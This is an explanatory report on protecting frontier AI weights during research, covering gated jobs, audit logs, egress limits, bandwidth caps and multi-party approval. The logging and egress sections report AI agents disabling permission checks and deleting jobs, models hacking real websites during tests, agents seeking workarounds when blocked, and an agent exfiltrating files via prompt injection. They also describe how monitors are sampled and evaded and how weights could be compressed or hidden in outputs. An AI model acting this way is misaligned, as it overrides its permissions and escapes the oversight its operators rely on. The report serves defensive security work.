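Some errors come from small misunderstandings of the interface. In NNsight, some parts of a model return a single array, while others return a tuple of several arrays. A researcher writes `.output[0]` to take the first array from a tuple. If the output is instead a single array covering a batch of prompts, the same code selects the first prompt. A steering experiment would then change only that prompt, and the researcher might conclude that steering hardly works. Code placed after an unlimited loop over generated tokens may also not run, so *nnsight* recommends setting a fixed limit on these loops.

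Other errors occur on the server, where the researcher can't see them. vLLM mixes tokens from several people's requests into one batch. *vLLM-Lens* has to track which tokens belong to whom, so that it steers only the right tokens and returns each person's own activations. A tracking mistake could match activations to the wrong text. A probe trained on them would perform badly, and the researcher might report that the model doesn't represent the property the probe was meant to detect.

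Michaelov and colleagues point out that the server's operators might also change the quantization, hardware or software, any of which can affect a model's behaviour. The service should therefore attach details of all three to every result.

Researchers can catch many of these errors with tests whose answers they know in advance:

1. **Change nothing.** Add a vector of zeros, or replace an activation with itself. The output should match an ordinary run except for rounding.
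2. **Make a change that must matter.** Set a whole layer's output to zero for every prompt. If any answer's probabilities stay exactly the same, the edit didn't reach that prompt.
3. **Run a prompt alone and in a crowd.** Send it by itself, then together with many unrelated prompts. Small numerical differences are normal, but a large one suggests that the server has mixed up the requests.
4. **Rebuild a known result.** Have the server apply the final layer to the last activations and compare the scores with the model's own. A mismatch points to the wrong layer, token or precision.
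5. **Shuffle the labels.** A probe trained on randomly relabelled examples should do no better than chance on new ones. If it does, examples have probably leaked from the training set into the test set.
6. **Compare with a local copy.** Run the same code on a small open model, once on the researcher's own machine and once through the service.

None of these tests requires access to the weights, and the service could run most of them automatically after every software update. The comparison with a local copy is the most thorough, but it can miss a fault that appears only when a model runs across several machines. The example model always does, so the service should also keep a set of reference prompts with stored activations from a run that its engineers have checked by hand. A researcher who gets a surprising result can then rerun the reference set before trying to explain it.

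## Replacing interactive access with reviewed jobs and audited notebooks

A mediated API supports only the experiments its engineers foresaw. To test a custom kernel, try a new quantization method or search the weight matrices for an unexpected pattern, researchers must run their own code on a machine that holds the weights. They usually do this in an interactive session, one command at a time. A company can replace the session with gated jobs, which run only after review, or with audited notebooks, which stay interactive but record everything.

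### Why an interactive session is hard to secure

A shell is a program that runs the commands a user types. Google has removed shell access to its production machines, which run its live services, for most of its staff. *How Google protects its production services* (2024) explains that a shell lets an account run arbitrary code in a way that is hard to audit. Whoever controls the account could change a running program, steal credentials or set up lasting access. They could also read the weights if the example model were loaded on the machine.

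Recording the commands offers limited protection. If a researcher types `python analyse.py`, the log shows the script's name but not what the script did. Google searches its shell logs for malicious behaviour, but acknowledges that this kind of detection is reactive and that attackers can evade it. A thief could copy the example model in 13 minutes, so reviewing the log the next morning would not prevent the theft.

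A command's effect also depends on the commands before it. For example, running `save(x)` is harmless if `x` is a chart but amounts to stealing weights if `x` is a layer of the model. Someone watching a live session has to keep track of earlier commands as new ones run, whereas a reviewer can read the whole program before any of it runs.

### A gated job from commit to release

Suppose a team has a new way of compressing the example model to 4 bits per weight and wants to know how much accuracy the final weights lose. The job could go through these steps:

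1. **Commit.** The researcher saves the code in a shared repository, which gives that exact version a fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint.
2. **Automatic checks.** Software confirms that the code uses only permitted libraries, opens no network connections and lists every file it will write, with a maximum size for each. This job lists one file of error scores, up to 1 megabyte.
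3. **Human review.** A second person reads the code and checks that it does what the request describes.
4. **Signing.** A build service turns the reviewed version into a program and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.
5. **Queueing.** The job waits for free chips. The scheduler gives it access to the one checkpoint named in the request.
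6. **Running.** A machine in the weight enclave verifies the signature and starts the program. Nobody has a shell on that machine, so the researcher sees only whether the job is waiting, running, finished or failed.
7. **Inspection.** Software compares the output with the list from step 2. A person looks at anything unusual.
8. **Release and logging.** The researcher receives the scores. The compressed copy of the model stays in the enclave. The log keeps the code's fingerprint, the checkpoint, the names of the researcher and reviewer, the times and a fingerprint of the results.

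The signature proves that the program came from the reviewed code, but not that the review was good. A reviewed program can also load unreviewed files, such as a settings file or a library it downloads at startup. Some common formats for saved Python data can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. The fingerprint therefore has to cover every input except the weights and approved datasets.

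A dishonest researcher could hide stolen data in a job's results, for instance in the last digits of each score. With 100,000 scores and 2 hidden bytes in each, the researcher could smuggle out 200 kilobytes per job. Copying the example model would take 5 million such jobs, so inspecting outputs can protect weights well even if inspectors miss the hidden data. Inspection is much less effective at protecting a secret training recipe, because a recipe might fit in a single job's results.

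### The weight enclave in the SL5 draft

Thiergart's draft standard for SL5 (version 0.1, March 2026) would require something like this process for all work that directly touches the most sensitive models. Training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability would all take place inside weight enclaves. Every program would have to be tested and signed before it could run in an enclave, and programs not on the approved list would be blocked. The draft also prohibits interactive coding environments inside an enclave, which rules out even audited notebooks.

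The rule would also apply on the chips, where each accelerator would check the signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that carry out single calculations. This would not prevent what the draft calls a composition attack, in which someone combines approved operations to do something nobody approved. For example, one operation might copy a layer into temporary memory and another might return its contents. Chips could guard against this by accepting operations only in an approved order, or by running only larger, combined operations that engineers have verified as a unit. The draft leaves open whether either method is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. Interpretability looks like the hardest case because researchers often change the order of operations between experiments.

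Each enclave would occupy a single facility. A company could have an enclave in each of two data centres but could not connect them directly by network. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit, such as a 1 TB checkpoint, would have to travel on an encrypted storage device. Thiergart acknowledges that training one model across several sites might be infeasible under this rule and asks for evidence that could change it.

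On the wider protected network outside the enclaves, researchers could run code that has not passed full human review. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves would also take place there, on confined machines with few privileges. An AI agent could therefore try many ideas quickly, but could reach a protected model only through an interface.

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft, worked with security staff from frontier companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but those contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft gives no evidence of how well researchers could work inside such an enclave.

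### What an audited notebook can prove

A notebook divides code into short blocks called cells. The researcher runs a cell, sees its output below and decides what to try next. An audited version adds a few steps:

1. The researcher opens the notebook through a service that checks their identity and the grant for this project.
2. When the researcher runs a cell, the service records the text of the cell before sending it to the machine that executes it.
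3. The machine runs the cell in a sandbox without internet access.
4. The service records the output, then either shows it at once or holds it until someone has checked it.
5. The service adds each entry to a log that the researcher can't edit. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that removing or altering an entry breaks the chain.

The notebook service's log can prove which account submitted what text, when it did so, and what output it received. With the exact software versions and checkpoint, an investigator can rerun the logged cells and check whether the results match. The saved notebook isn't enough for this, because researchers can run cells out of order and edit or delete them afterwards.

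The log can't prove who was at the keyboard. It also doesn't show everything a cell did, since one line can call a library with thousands of lines, and a cell that displays "done" may have written files that don't appear in its output. An investigator who reruns the cells may find those files, but only by looking for them. The log also shows little about intent, because a researcher who reads every layer might be planning a theft or computing an average.

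The security and speed of an audited notebook depend heavily on whether someone checks outputs before release. If the researcher sees each output immediately and an auditor reads the log later, the audit deters staff who expect to keep their jobs but does little to stop someone who is about to leave or an outsider using a stolen account. If someone must check every output first, the notebook is no longer much faster than a series of reviewed jobs.

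A better arrangement is to run the notebook on the research network and let its cells reach the model only through the mediated API. Researchers can then use ordinary Python to plot results and choose the next experiment, while the server limits what any cell can do to the model. This also fits the SL5 draft, since no interactive code runs in the enclave. Researchers would submit gated jobs for whatever the API can't do.

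### How Google replaced shells for its engineers

Google removed shell access in stages. It first routed shell connections through a central system that authorised and logged them, then removed access that people could use without someone else's approval. The replacement for the shell depended on how predictable the work was.

Teams that had always run the same few commands received narrow APIs, which Google prefers because they are the safest option and the easiest to audit. Teams that can't predict their commands use a safe proxy, a program that runs commands on their behalf. According to Google's guidance on these proxies, the target machine accepts calls only from the proxy, so an engineer can't bypass it. The proxy can immediately run a harmless command, such as one that shows memory use, and require another person's approval for one that deletes files. A few teams that work on low-level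 infrastructure still use a shell, but only after someone else agrees.

Engineers also no longer hold powerful permissions all the time. An eligible engineer must request a temporary grant, give a business reason and get a colleague's approval. The grant typically lasts less than a day.

Google employees have reported that restricting manual changes to production systems could also reduce outages. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk, describes a rule that every production change must come from automation, pass a software check first or use an audited emergency route. Google staff examined a sample of outage reports and estimated that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. According to the slides, published by USENIX (2019), the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system. The 13% estimate comes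 from people who were promoting the system, but it is plausible because many outages begin with mistakes that also happen on research clusters, such as a typing error or a test run on the wrong machine.

The precedent is weaker for research than for routine maintenance. Google requires most production programs to come from peer-reviewed code, but says this can slow the early development of new systems and experiments that involve no sensitive data. It therefore lets some programs run on separate development machines without meeting the requirement. Research on a frontier model is just as exploratory but involves sensitive data, so a company can't avoid the slowdown by exempting it.

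### OpenSAFELY

Medical researchers in England already do exploratory work on a national scale by submitting code to run on data they never see. They use OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying patient records, which stay in the data centres of the companies that supply software to doctors' surgeries. In typical research environments, by contrast, researchers open the data through a remote desktop, according to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper on the platform's design. The platform covers more than 99% of England's population. By December 2024, researchers from 32 organisations had used it for 181 projects and published 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024*.

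The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute describes the process in *How OpenSAFELY works* (2025). Researchers write their analysis on their own computers and test it on dummy data, which has the same form as real records but describes no real patients. They put the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and submit it. The platform runs it automatically inside the data centre. Researchers then view summary tables, graphs and log files in Airlock, a tool that stays within the secure environment and blocks very large files and certain file types. A public web page lists every job.

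Researchers who want to take a result out must check it themselves and explain what each file shows. Two trained checkers then mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and the researcher receives the files once both have approved. The checkers have passed an exam and, like the researchers, have no direct access to the records. Most checks take under 30 minutes, but the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports only that the majority of requests are finished in fewer than seven days. When a request takes several days, nearly all of that time must therefore be spent waiting in the queue or making changes. Hiring more checkers would probably shorten the wait more than speeding up each check.

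A week's wait is tolerable partly because researchers can see their results in Airlock before anyone approves them for release. They can notice a mistake, correct the code and run it again, and need the checkers only for what they want to publish or use elsewhere. An AI company should also separate viewing results from releasing them. A researcher could then view charts in a secure workspace within seconds and request the release of only a few.

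Checkers could also review most AI results faster than OpenSAFELY's checkers review medical ones. A medical table can disclose a private fact in a few bytes if one of its rows covers only one patient, but a chart of a few kilobytes can't contain a 1 TB model. To protect weights, checking the code matters more than checking the results, because approved code runs in the same environment as the weights.

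Not all of OpenSAFELY's advantages apply to interpretability research. The Bennett Institute considers it a benefit that dummy data encourages researchers to start from a hypothesis and discourages them from changing course midway, which can bias a medical study. But interpretability researchers often have no hypothesis until they notice something odd in the data, so the same restriction mostly hinders them.

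### The cost of waiting for review

A researcher whose experiments take 30 minutes each, including the time to read the result and change the code, can complete 16 in an eight-hour day. If each one must first wait 45 minutes for review:

No review: 480 minutes ÷ 30 = 16 experiments
Every experiment reviewed: 480 ÷ (30 + 45) = 6.4, so 6 complete experiments
One in ten reviewed: 480 ÷ (30 + 0.1 × 45) = 13.9, or about 14

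Reviewing every experiment cuts the number that can be run in a day by more than half, while reviewing one in ten cuts it by about an eighth. A 45-minute review adds only about 9% to an eight-hour training run, so review slows quick, repeated experiments the most.

The calculation assumes that each experiment depends on the last and that the researcher does nothing else while waiting. Someone with ten independent ideas can submit them together and lose only 45 minutes. The figures illustrate delay but don't measure lost productivity, which may be larger if people lose their train of thought or smaller if they plan more carefully.

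If a company reviews one in ten jobs at random, a malicious job has a 90% chance of running unread, and a thief may need to succeed only once. A better rule is to have a person review new code and to let approved code run again with different settings. For instance, a reviewer could approve a script for any layer from 1 to 100 and any strength from 0 to 10, and the researcher could then run hundreds of variations without another review. The system has to reject any setting outside those ranges, including text entered in place of a number.

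### Debugging with dummy models

New code rarely works the first time. If half of all submissions fail because of simple errors, a researcher who can submit six experiments a day for review gets only three results. Every failure also wastes a reviewer's time.

Researchers can also catch many of these errors before submission by testing their code on a dummy model with random weights, like those used for speed tests. A version of the example model with 2 layers and a hidden width of 256 would run on a laptop and reveal misspelled names, missing files and output in the wrong format. It would miss memory shortages and faults that appear only when a model runs across several machines. To catch those, the company can provide a full-size dummy on the research network. The full-size dummy needs as many chips as the real model, but a thief who copied it would get only the architecture and random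 numbers.

Some errors depend on trained weights. A compression method might work on random weights but fail on the real ones because a few of the model's learned values are unusually large. Researchers can look for these errors on an open model first, but some will appear only in the enclave.

When a job fails in the enclave, the researcher needs to find out why without a shell. The enclave could return the type of error, the line of code, the shapes of the arrays involved and the amount of memory in use, but no values from inside the model. That is enough to fix most crashes. If a job runs without crashing but gives a wrong answer, the researcher could submit a second job that compares averages at several points with those from a trusted run.

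### Emergency access and approval by habit

Some fixes are too urgent to wait for review. If a fault stops a training run on 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a 45-minute delay wastes $15,000. Engineers need a way to bypass review in an emergency, but attackers will look for it too.

Google keeps this kind of emergency route narrow. For the services most critical to its security, even emergency access needs another person's approval, except in a lockout, when the approval system itself might be broken. Google keeps the keys for that case offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records a full transcript whenever someone uses them. It also audits each emergency grant for its most sensitive systems, aiming to improve its tools so that nobody needs the same grant again. An AI company could count its emergency sessions each month to check how well its gated jobs are working. If the number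 keeps rising, the gated jobs are probably too slow.

Reviewers can also weaken the system by approving jobs out of habit. Suppose 50 researchers each submit six jobs a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every job would take 75 hours a day, or more than nine full-time reviewers. If each researcher instead runs 14 experiments a day and one in ten is reviewed, the work falls to 17.5 hours, or just over two reviewers. A company that requires review of all 300 daily jobs but hires only two reviewers will get approvals from people who haven't read the code.

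A company can test how carefully its reviewers read by planting faulty jobs, such as a script that writes some of a layer's weights into its results, and counting how many they approve. Reviewers should also have time set aside for reviews and be able to understand the code. A security engineer may not notice that an interpretability script collects far more activations than it needs, but another interpretability researcher probably would.

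### Gaps in the logs at Anthropic

A log is useful only if it covers the people and programs that matter. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its own logging in a risk report published on 14 August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts the case. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

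Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the time of the report, its monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Where Anthropic did monitor internal use, it often checked only a sample, as ai.rud.is reports:

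| Internal AI traffic | Share that the monitor checked |
|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent programs | All |
| Other extended reasoning that involved tools | 5% |
| Consequential tool actions in common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involved tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If a monitor checks each action with an independent probability of 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that it checks none of an agent's 100 actions. After software removed false alarms, researchers read about 50 cases a week. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

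Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had since extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. The risk is growing because Anthropic now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

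Even complete logs can go unread. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during evaluations, and that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its stored transcripts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that this review missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and the company then widened the review to about 481 million transcripts.

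Gated jobs make gaps in logging easier to prevent, because the enclave can create the log itself and block any job it can't record. Neither an employee's settings nor an agent's old instructions could then turn logging off. Someone still has to read the log, but a short record of approved jobs is much easier to read than millions of transcripts.

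## Limiting what can leave: workstations and outbound traffic

Signed code and complete logs offer little protection once an attacker controls the machine that runs the approved jobs. But the attacker still has to move a terabyte of data off that machine, and a company can make this slow and easy to notice. It can layer limits, from the cluster's network connections to the room where a researcher sits.

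### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Most networks allow outbound connections by default. Default-deny egress blocks them unless a rule allows them. This suits a research cluster because a training job needs to reach only a few outside addresses, so the list of allowed addresses is short. A list of forbidden addresses would always be out of date, because an attacker can rent a server at a new address within minutes.

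OpenAI was already restricting its research network this way in 2024. Anthropic reported on 31 August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The change was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much research it lost.

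A default block also has to work as intended. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests reached the internet because of a mistake in the test environment of an outside company, which ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies as the startup Irregular. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they attacked were real.

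Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. It now asks evaluators to check the block on internet access before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision. It also recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the block fails, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may confuse the model.

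### Approved destinations and the proxy

Few clusters can work with every connection closed, because jobs may need to reach storage in another region or a model's API. These connections can go through a proxy, a server that contacts outside addresses on a job's behalf:

1. The job asks the proxy for an address.
2. The proxy identifies the job and checks whether that job may use the address.
3. It logs the request and the amount of data.
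4. It makes the connection and passes the reply back.

The network blocks every other route, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all.

Data sent to an approved destination can still reach the wrong person. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent sent files to the attacker's account on an approved service. Cloud storage has the same weakness, since one address may serve millions of customers. Approval should therefore cover the account as well as the address. For example, the proxy can add the company's key to each request and reject any request that already contains another key.

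### Why weights suit a bandwidth cap

A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave, wherever it is going. For the example model:

1 TB × 8 = 8 trillion bits
8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds, or 93 days

| Cap on outbound data | Time to move the 1 TB of weights | Data that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 10.8 TB |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 108 GB |
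| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 10.8 GB |

Even the tightest of these caps, 10.8 GB a day, allows a lot of research output. That is enough for 54,000 200-kilobyte charts or about 2.7 billion tokens of text. The same cap would be nearly useless for protecting a 5-megabyte customer list, which could be sent in 40 seconds. A cap is more useful for weights because, unlike most company secrets, they are much larger than most of what people legitimately need to send.

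The cap has to apply to the total traffic across all exits. Ten connections limited to 1 Mbit/s each would together let the weights out in 9.3 days. A device separate from the servers has to enforce the cap, because an attacker who controls a server can change its settings. The draft SL5 standard would set the cap in hardware.

A cap helps mainly by giving defenders more time to notice a theft. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of catching the thief on any given day. A theft that takes 9.3 days succeeds 62% of the time, and one that takes 93 days succeeds less than 1% of the time. But if the daily chance is only 0.1%, the 93-day theft succeeds 91% of the time. Anthropic therefore combines its caps with detection, so its security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual.

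### Limiting the total instead of the rate

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a stricter limit on outbound traffic, which keeps the total data a data centre ever sends out smaller than the model's weights. An attacker then can't extract the model over the network, even with full control of the data centre's servers. This could work for a company's best model if the text it generates over its lifetime takes up about as much space as its weights.

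Redwood's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives an economic reason to expect the text a model generates to be comparable in size to its weights. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. A company that expected its model to generate vastly more text than that would probably do better to spend more on training. The proposal's main uncertainty is the actual ratio of generated text to parameters. In reply to a reader, the proposal's defenders called comparable sizes "a core assumption".

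If the example model sent its customers 1 trillion tokens, they would take up 4 TB at 4 bytes each, four times the size of the weights. Compression could shrink the text to about the size of the weights. The sender and receiver would both run a weaker model that predicts the example model's text, and the sender would transmit only the information needed to correct the predictions, so text that the weaker model predicts well would take up almost no space.

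*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research reduced some text to about a tenth of its size this way, which would shrink the 4 TB to 400 GB. Rinberg and colleagues got down to about 3%, which would leave 120 GB, by first asking a model to rewrite its answers more briefly. Shorter answers may satisfy customers, but they don't work for researchers who study a model's exact wording.

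Redwood Research estimates about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply force attackers to enter the building to get the weights, and a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. These odds are rough, because the author isn't a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject. The proposal dates from 2024, before long reasoning traces were common. Redwood suggests keeping such traces in the data centre unless someone needs to read them.

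A cluster used only for research can have a much tighter outbound limit than one that also serves customers, which is a good reason to separate the two. Redwood suggests three zones: an inner one with the weights, a middle one where approved researchers work, and an outer one that connects to the outside world. Researchers can then receive fairly large results in the middle zone while very little crosses the outer boundary.

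### Where the size argument weakens

Thieves can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink 16-bit weights at least sixteenfold with little loss of quality. The example model already uses 8 bits per weight, so the equivalent reduction is about eightfold. That cuts the 93 days to 12 and raises the thief's chance of escaping the 5% daily check from under 1% to 55%. The main test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the figure for a trillion-parameter model is uncertain. A company should still set its cap by the smallest version of the model worth stealing, rather than by the size of the file.

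Caps also protect smaller models less well. At 1 Mbit/s, an attacker could copy out a model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 1 byte each, in under three days. Small models also tend to serve more requests, so they need more outbound bandwidth even though their weights take up less space.

Some research results are so large that the cap would slow their export considerably. At 1 Mbit/s, the 17 GB sparse autoencoder from the example would take 38 hours to export, and a million reasoning traces would take almost four days. Activations collected in bulk can be larger than the weights. Keeping this material on the research network and reviewing the occasional export is safer than raising the cap for everyone.

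An attacker may also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking for this by working out which words the model would have chosen with the same random seed. If the answer that left differs too much from this prediction, someone may have altered it to carry data. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a working prototype on its production systems that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, mainly to reveal tampering with the model. These checks suit ordinary answers better than research results, because the company can't know what a new experiment should produce without running it twice.

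Caps on outbound data don't protect secrets that fit in a paragraph, and useful information can be even smaller. In one experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, a small model generated ten yes-or-no questions about each problem and a stronger model answered them, so the answers carried only 10 bits per problem. The small model then solved 23% of a set of school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong and the stronger model could solve. It solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from working through the problems again.

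### Workstations that run only approved software

An attacker who can't get data out of the cluster directly may try to go through a researcher's laptop. Binary allowlisting makes this harder. Before a program starts, the operating system checks its fingerprint or signature against a list of approved programs and blocks it if there is no match. This can stop malware that no antivirus company has seen before.

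The control leaves a gap for researchers because Python has to be on the list and can run any script. A company could approve scripts one by one, but this would be tedious for people who edit them all day. It is easier to keep the laptop's list strict and let researchers run their scripts on the research network, where the proxy and caps apply.

Anthropic also allows only company-managed devices that it has explicitly approved to sign in to systems containing weights. Sensitive operations must come from approved network locations, so a thief can't simply use stolen credentials from another computer.

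### Terminals that store nothing

A thin terminal goes further by showing a remote screen and storing no research files. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose laptops with no USB or HDMI connections and a minimal operating system that only signs the user in and connects to the research environment. Because the researcher can still see text and type commands, data can still leave, but only slowly and with errors. Software can monitor for odd behaviour and lock the terminal remotely.

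The picture on a remote screen is outbound data, and it can use far more bandwidth than the results it shows. If each screen needs 5 Mbit/s, 100 researchers produce 500 Mbit/s of traffic, enough to carry the weights in 4.4 hours. The machine that draws the screen should sit on the research network, outside the weight enclave, so that only the results count against the enclave's tight cap. The company must still protect the connection from the research network to the terminals.

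A terminal also can't stop someone from photographing the screen. Photographs are a good way to steal a training recipe, though they are impractical for stealing a terabyte of data.

### Secure rooms, and the objections to them

The strictest layer is a room modelled on a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), where governments handle classified material. People leave their phones outside, guards control the entrance, and shielding blocks sound and radio signals. Staff regularly inspect the room for hidden devices. Volkov and colleagues recommend such rooms mainly for outside auditors, who need more than text access to do good work but might leak a model if they received a copy. They cite the Mistral leak of January 2024, in which an employee of a partner company reportedly released the weights.

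The rooms' two main drawbacks are the cost of building and maintaining them and the inconvenience of working in them. Volkov and colleagues believe that rooms in universities and AI hubs could easily be worth the money, but leave the calculation for later. They also ask whether working in one would lower an auditor's productivity by 20%, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten, but don't answer. That range is too wide to base a decision on, especially for staff who would use the room every day rather than for one audit.

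A shielded room also doesn't contain the computing power to run a frontier model, so it needs a connection to the cluster. An attacker who breaks into the cluster from elsewhere doesn't need to enter the room. Shielding therefore protects much better against careless or dishonest visitors than against hackers. It also makes ordinary work awkward, since researchers can't look up an error on their phones or bring in a laptop with their usual tools.

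One commenter on the proposal reported that defence policy staff tend to assume AI developers will end up in SCIFs, but was unsure whether this reflected experience or habit. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks are more informative because they arose while the company was planning a prototype. The plan in Anthropic's archive also included "green lines", limited remote connections into the isolated network, which suggests that the planners didn't consider complete isolation practical for every task.

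### How far Anthropic has got

Anthropic has published the longest public record of these controls. Most of the security measures in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) follow established practice elsewhere, but the company called its bandwidth caps a "more unique, experimental control". It described the first version of the caps as preliminary and hoped to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

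The caps helped even before they were tight enough to do that. Anthropic called them "a forcing function to understand and control" how data left its systems, and said this had improved detection and response. This is plausible, because engineers can't choose a sensible limit until they know which services send data out and how much. Measuring that traffic may also reveal a forgotten backup or a monitoring tool that sends far more data than anyone realised.

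| Control | How mature Anthropic said it was |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | "Preliminary" in May 2025; among its notable controls in February 2026 |
| Approved software on staff devices | In use by May 2025, against less sophisticated malware |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | In place on computing clusters by August 2026 |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests | In place by August 2026, as a preliminary measure |
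| Isolated research networks | Prototypes by October 2026, without matching physical security |
| Isolated systems for running models | Planned for "the near future" in October 2026 |

None of these statements gives the size of the cap. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the caps made large thefts of weights "more time-consuming and detectable". Its August risk report lists ten controls, including the caps and approved software. According to ai.rud.is, the public version hides caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In 2025 the company was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long a theft would take or how many routes avoid the limits.

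### What breaks for researchers

Blocking outbound traffic interrupts many ordinary tasks. Each has a usual remedy, but most remedies leave some delay.

| Task | Usual remedy | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | An internal mirror with checked copies | A wait for packages or versions it lacks |
| Downloading datasets | A staging area that scans files before passing them inward | Extra storage, and delay for data that changes often |
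| Tracking experiments on an outside website | The company's own copy of the service | Staff time to maintain it |
| Using coding agents that read the web | Stored documentation and an internal search service | Missing or outdated pages |
| Moving checkpoints between sites | A dedicated encrypted link or an encrypted drive | Approval, and a route that bypasses the cap |

With a package mirror, a machine that holds no weights downloads a specific version of a package, scans it and records its fingerprint. Machines in the cluster can then install that copy without contacting the internet. The outbound cap hardly affects the download, because a request of less than a kilobyte can bring in many gigabytes. If the company copies the most popular packages in advance and checks most others automatically, researchers will seldom have to wait for a manual check.

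Datasets follow a similar path through the staging area, but they are harder to check. A scan can find malware in a 500 GB collection of text but may miss instructions aimed at an AI agent that reads the text later. The agent should treat the data as untrusted even after the scan.

Web access for coding agents is the hardest item on the list to replace. An agent often needs current documentation, but a page it reads may contain planted instructions, and even a search query can leak a secret. One option is to use two agents, one that can search the web but can't see protected files, and another that works on the protected code and receives the first agent's notes. Someone still has to limit what the second agent may ask the first.

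Blocked connections may also lead agents to misbehave. Anthropic warns that when a test's target is offline or its task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to finish. A coding agent that can't install a package might do the same, so a reliable package mirror improves security as well as convenience.

Giving agents open internet access is also risky. ai.rud.is reports that when the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with deliberate internet access, agents acted against real targets in ten runs. The models had reduced safeguards and a hacking task, so the rate for ordinary coding would presumably be much lower. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with evaluators whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

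Checkpoints need an exception to the cap because the example model's 12 TB training state would take about three years to move at 1 Mbit/s, compared with 2 hours and 40 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. The company can limit the exception to a link between two fixed machines, open that link only for a scheduled transfer, and encrypt the checkpoint so that only the receiving enclave can read it. No single employee should be able to both open the link and choose its destination, because that person could send the weights out at full speed.

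## Requiring several people to approve copies and exports of weights

Multi-party approval requires at least two people to consent, so a thief who recruits only one employee or takes over only one account can't get an export approved.

The rule's best-known origin is in American nuclear missile launch centres, where two officers had to turn separate keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The agency's director then told Congress that it was working on a similar two-person rule for administrators. An AI researcher with raw weight access is in much the same position as Snowden was, because both jobs require broad access.

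### One export, from request to deletion

Suppose an interpretability team wants to study a late checkpoint of the example model in an enclave at a second site. A careful company could handle the request like this:

1. **Purpose.** The researcher describes the experiment and explains why the mediated API or a reviewed job at the first site wouldn't be enough.
2. **Files and destination.** The request gives the fingerprint of each file and the identity of the receiving machine. "The March checkpoints" would be too vague, because it could include several 12 TB training states when the team needs 1 TB of weights.
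3. **Approval.** One approver understands the research well enough to judge whether it needs the files. The other comes from a different reporting line, so the researcher's manager can't put pressure on both. Each confirms with a hardware key on their own device. If anyone edits the request, both approvals lapse.
4. **Permission.** The access service allows one transfer of these files to this machine within the next two hours. The transfer takes 13 minutes, so there is time to retry.
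5. **Transfer.** The sending machine encrypts the files so that only the receiving enclave can read them. The researcher never holds a copy.
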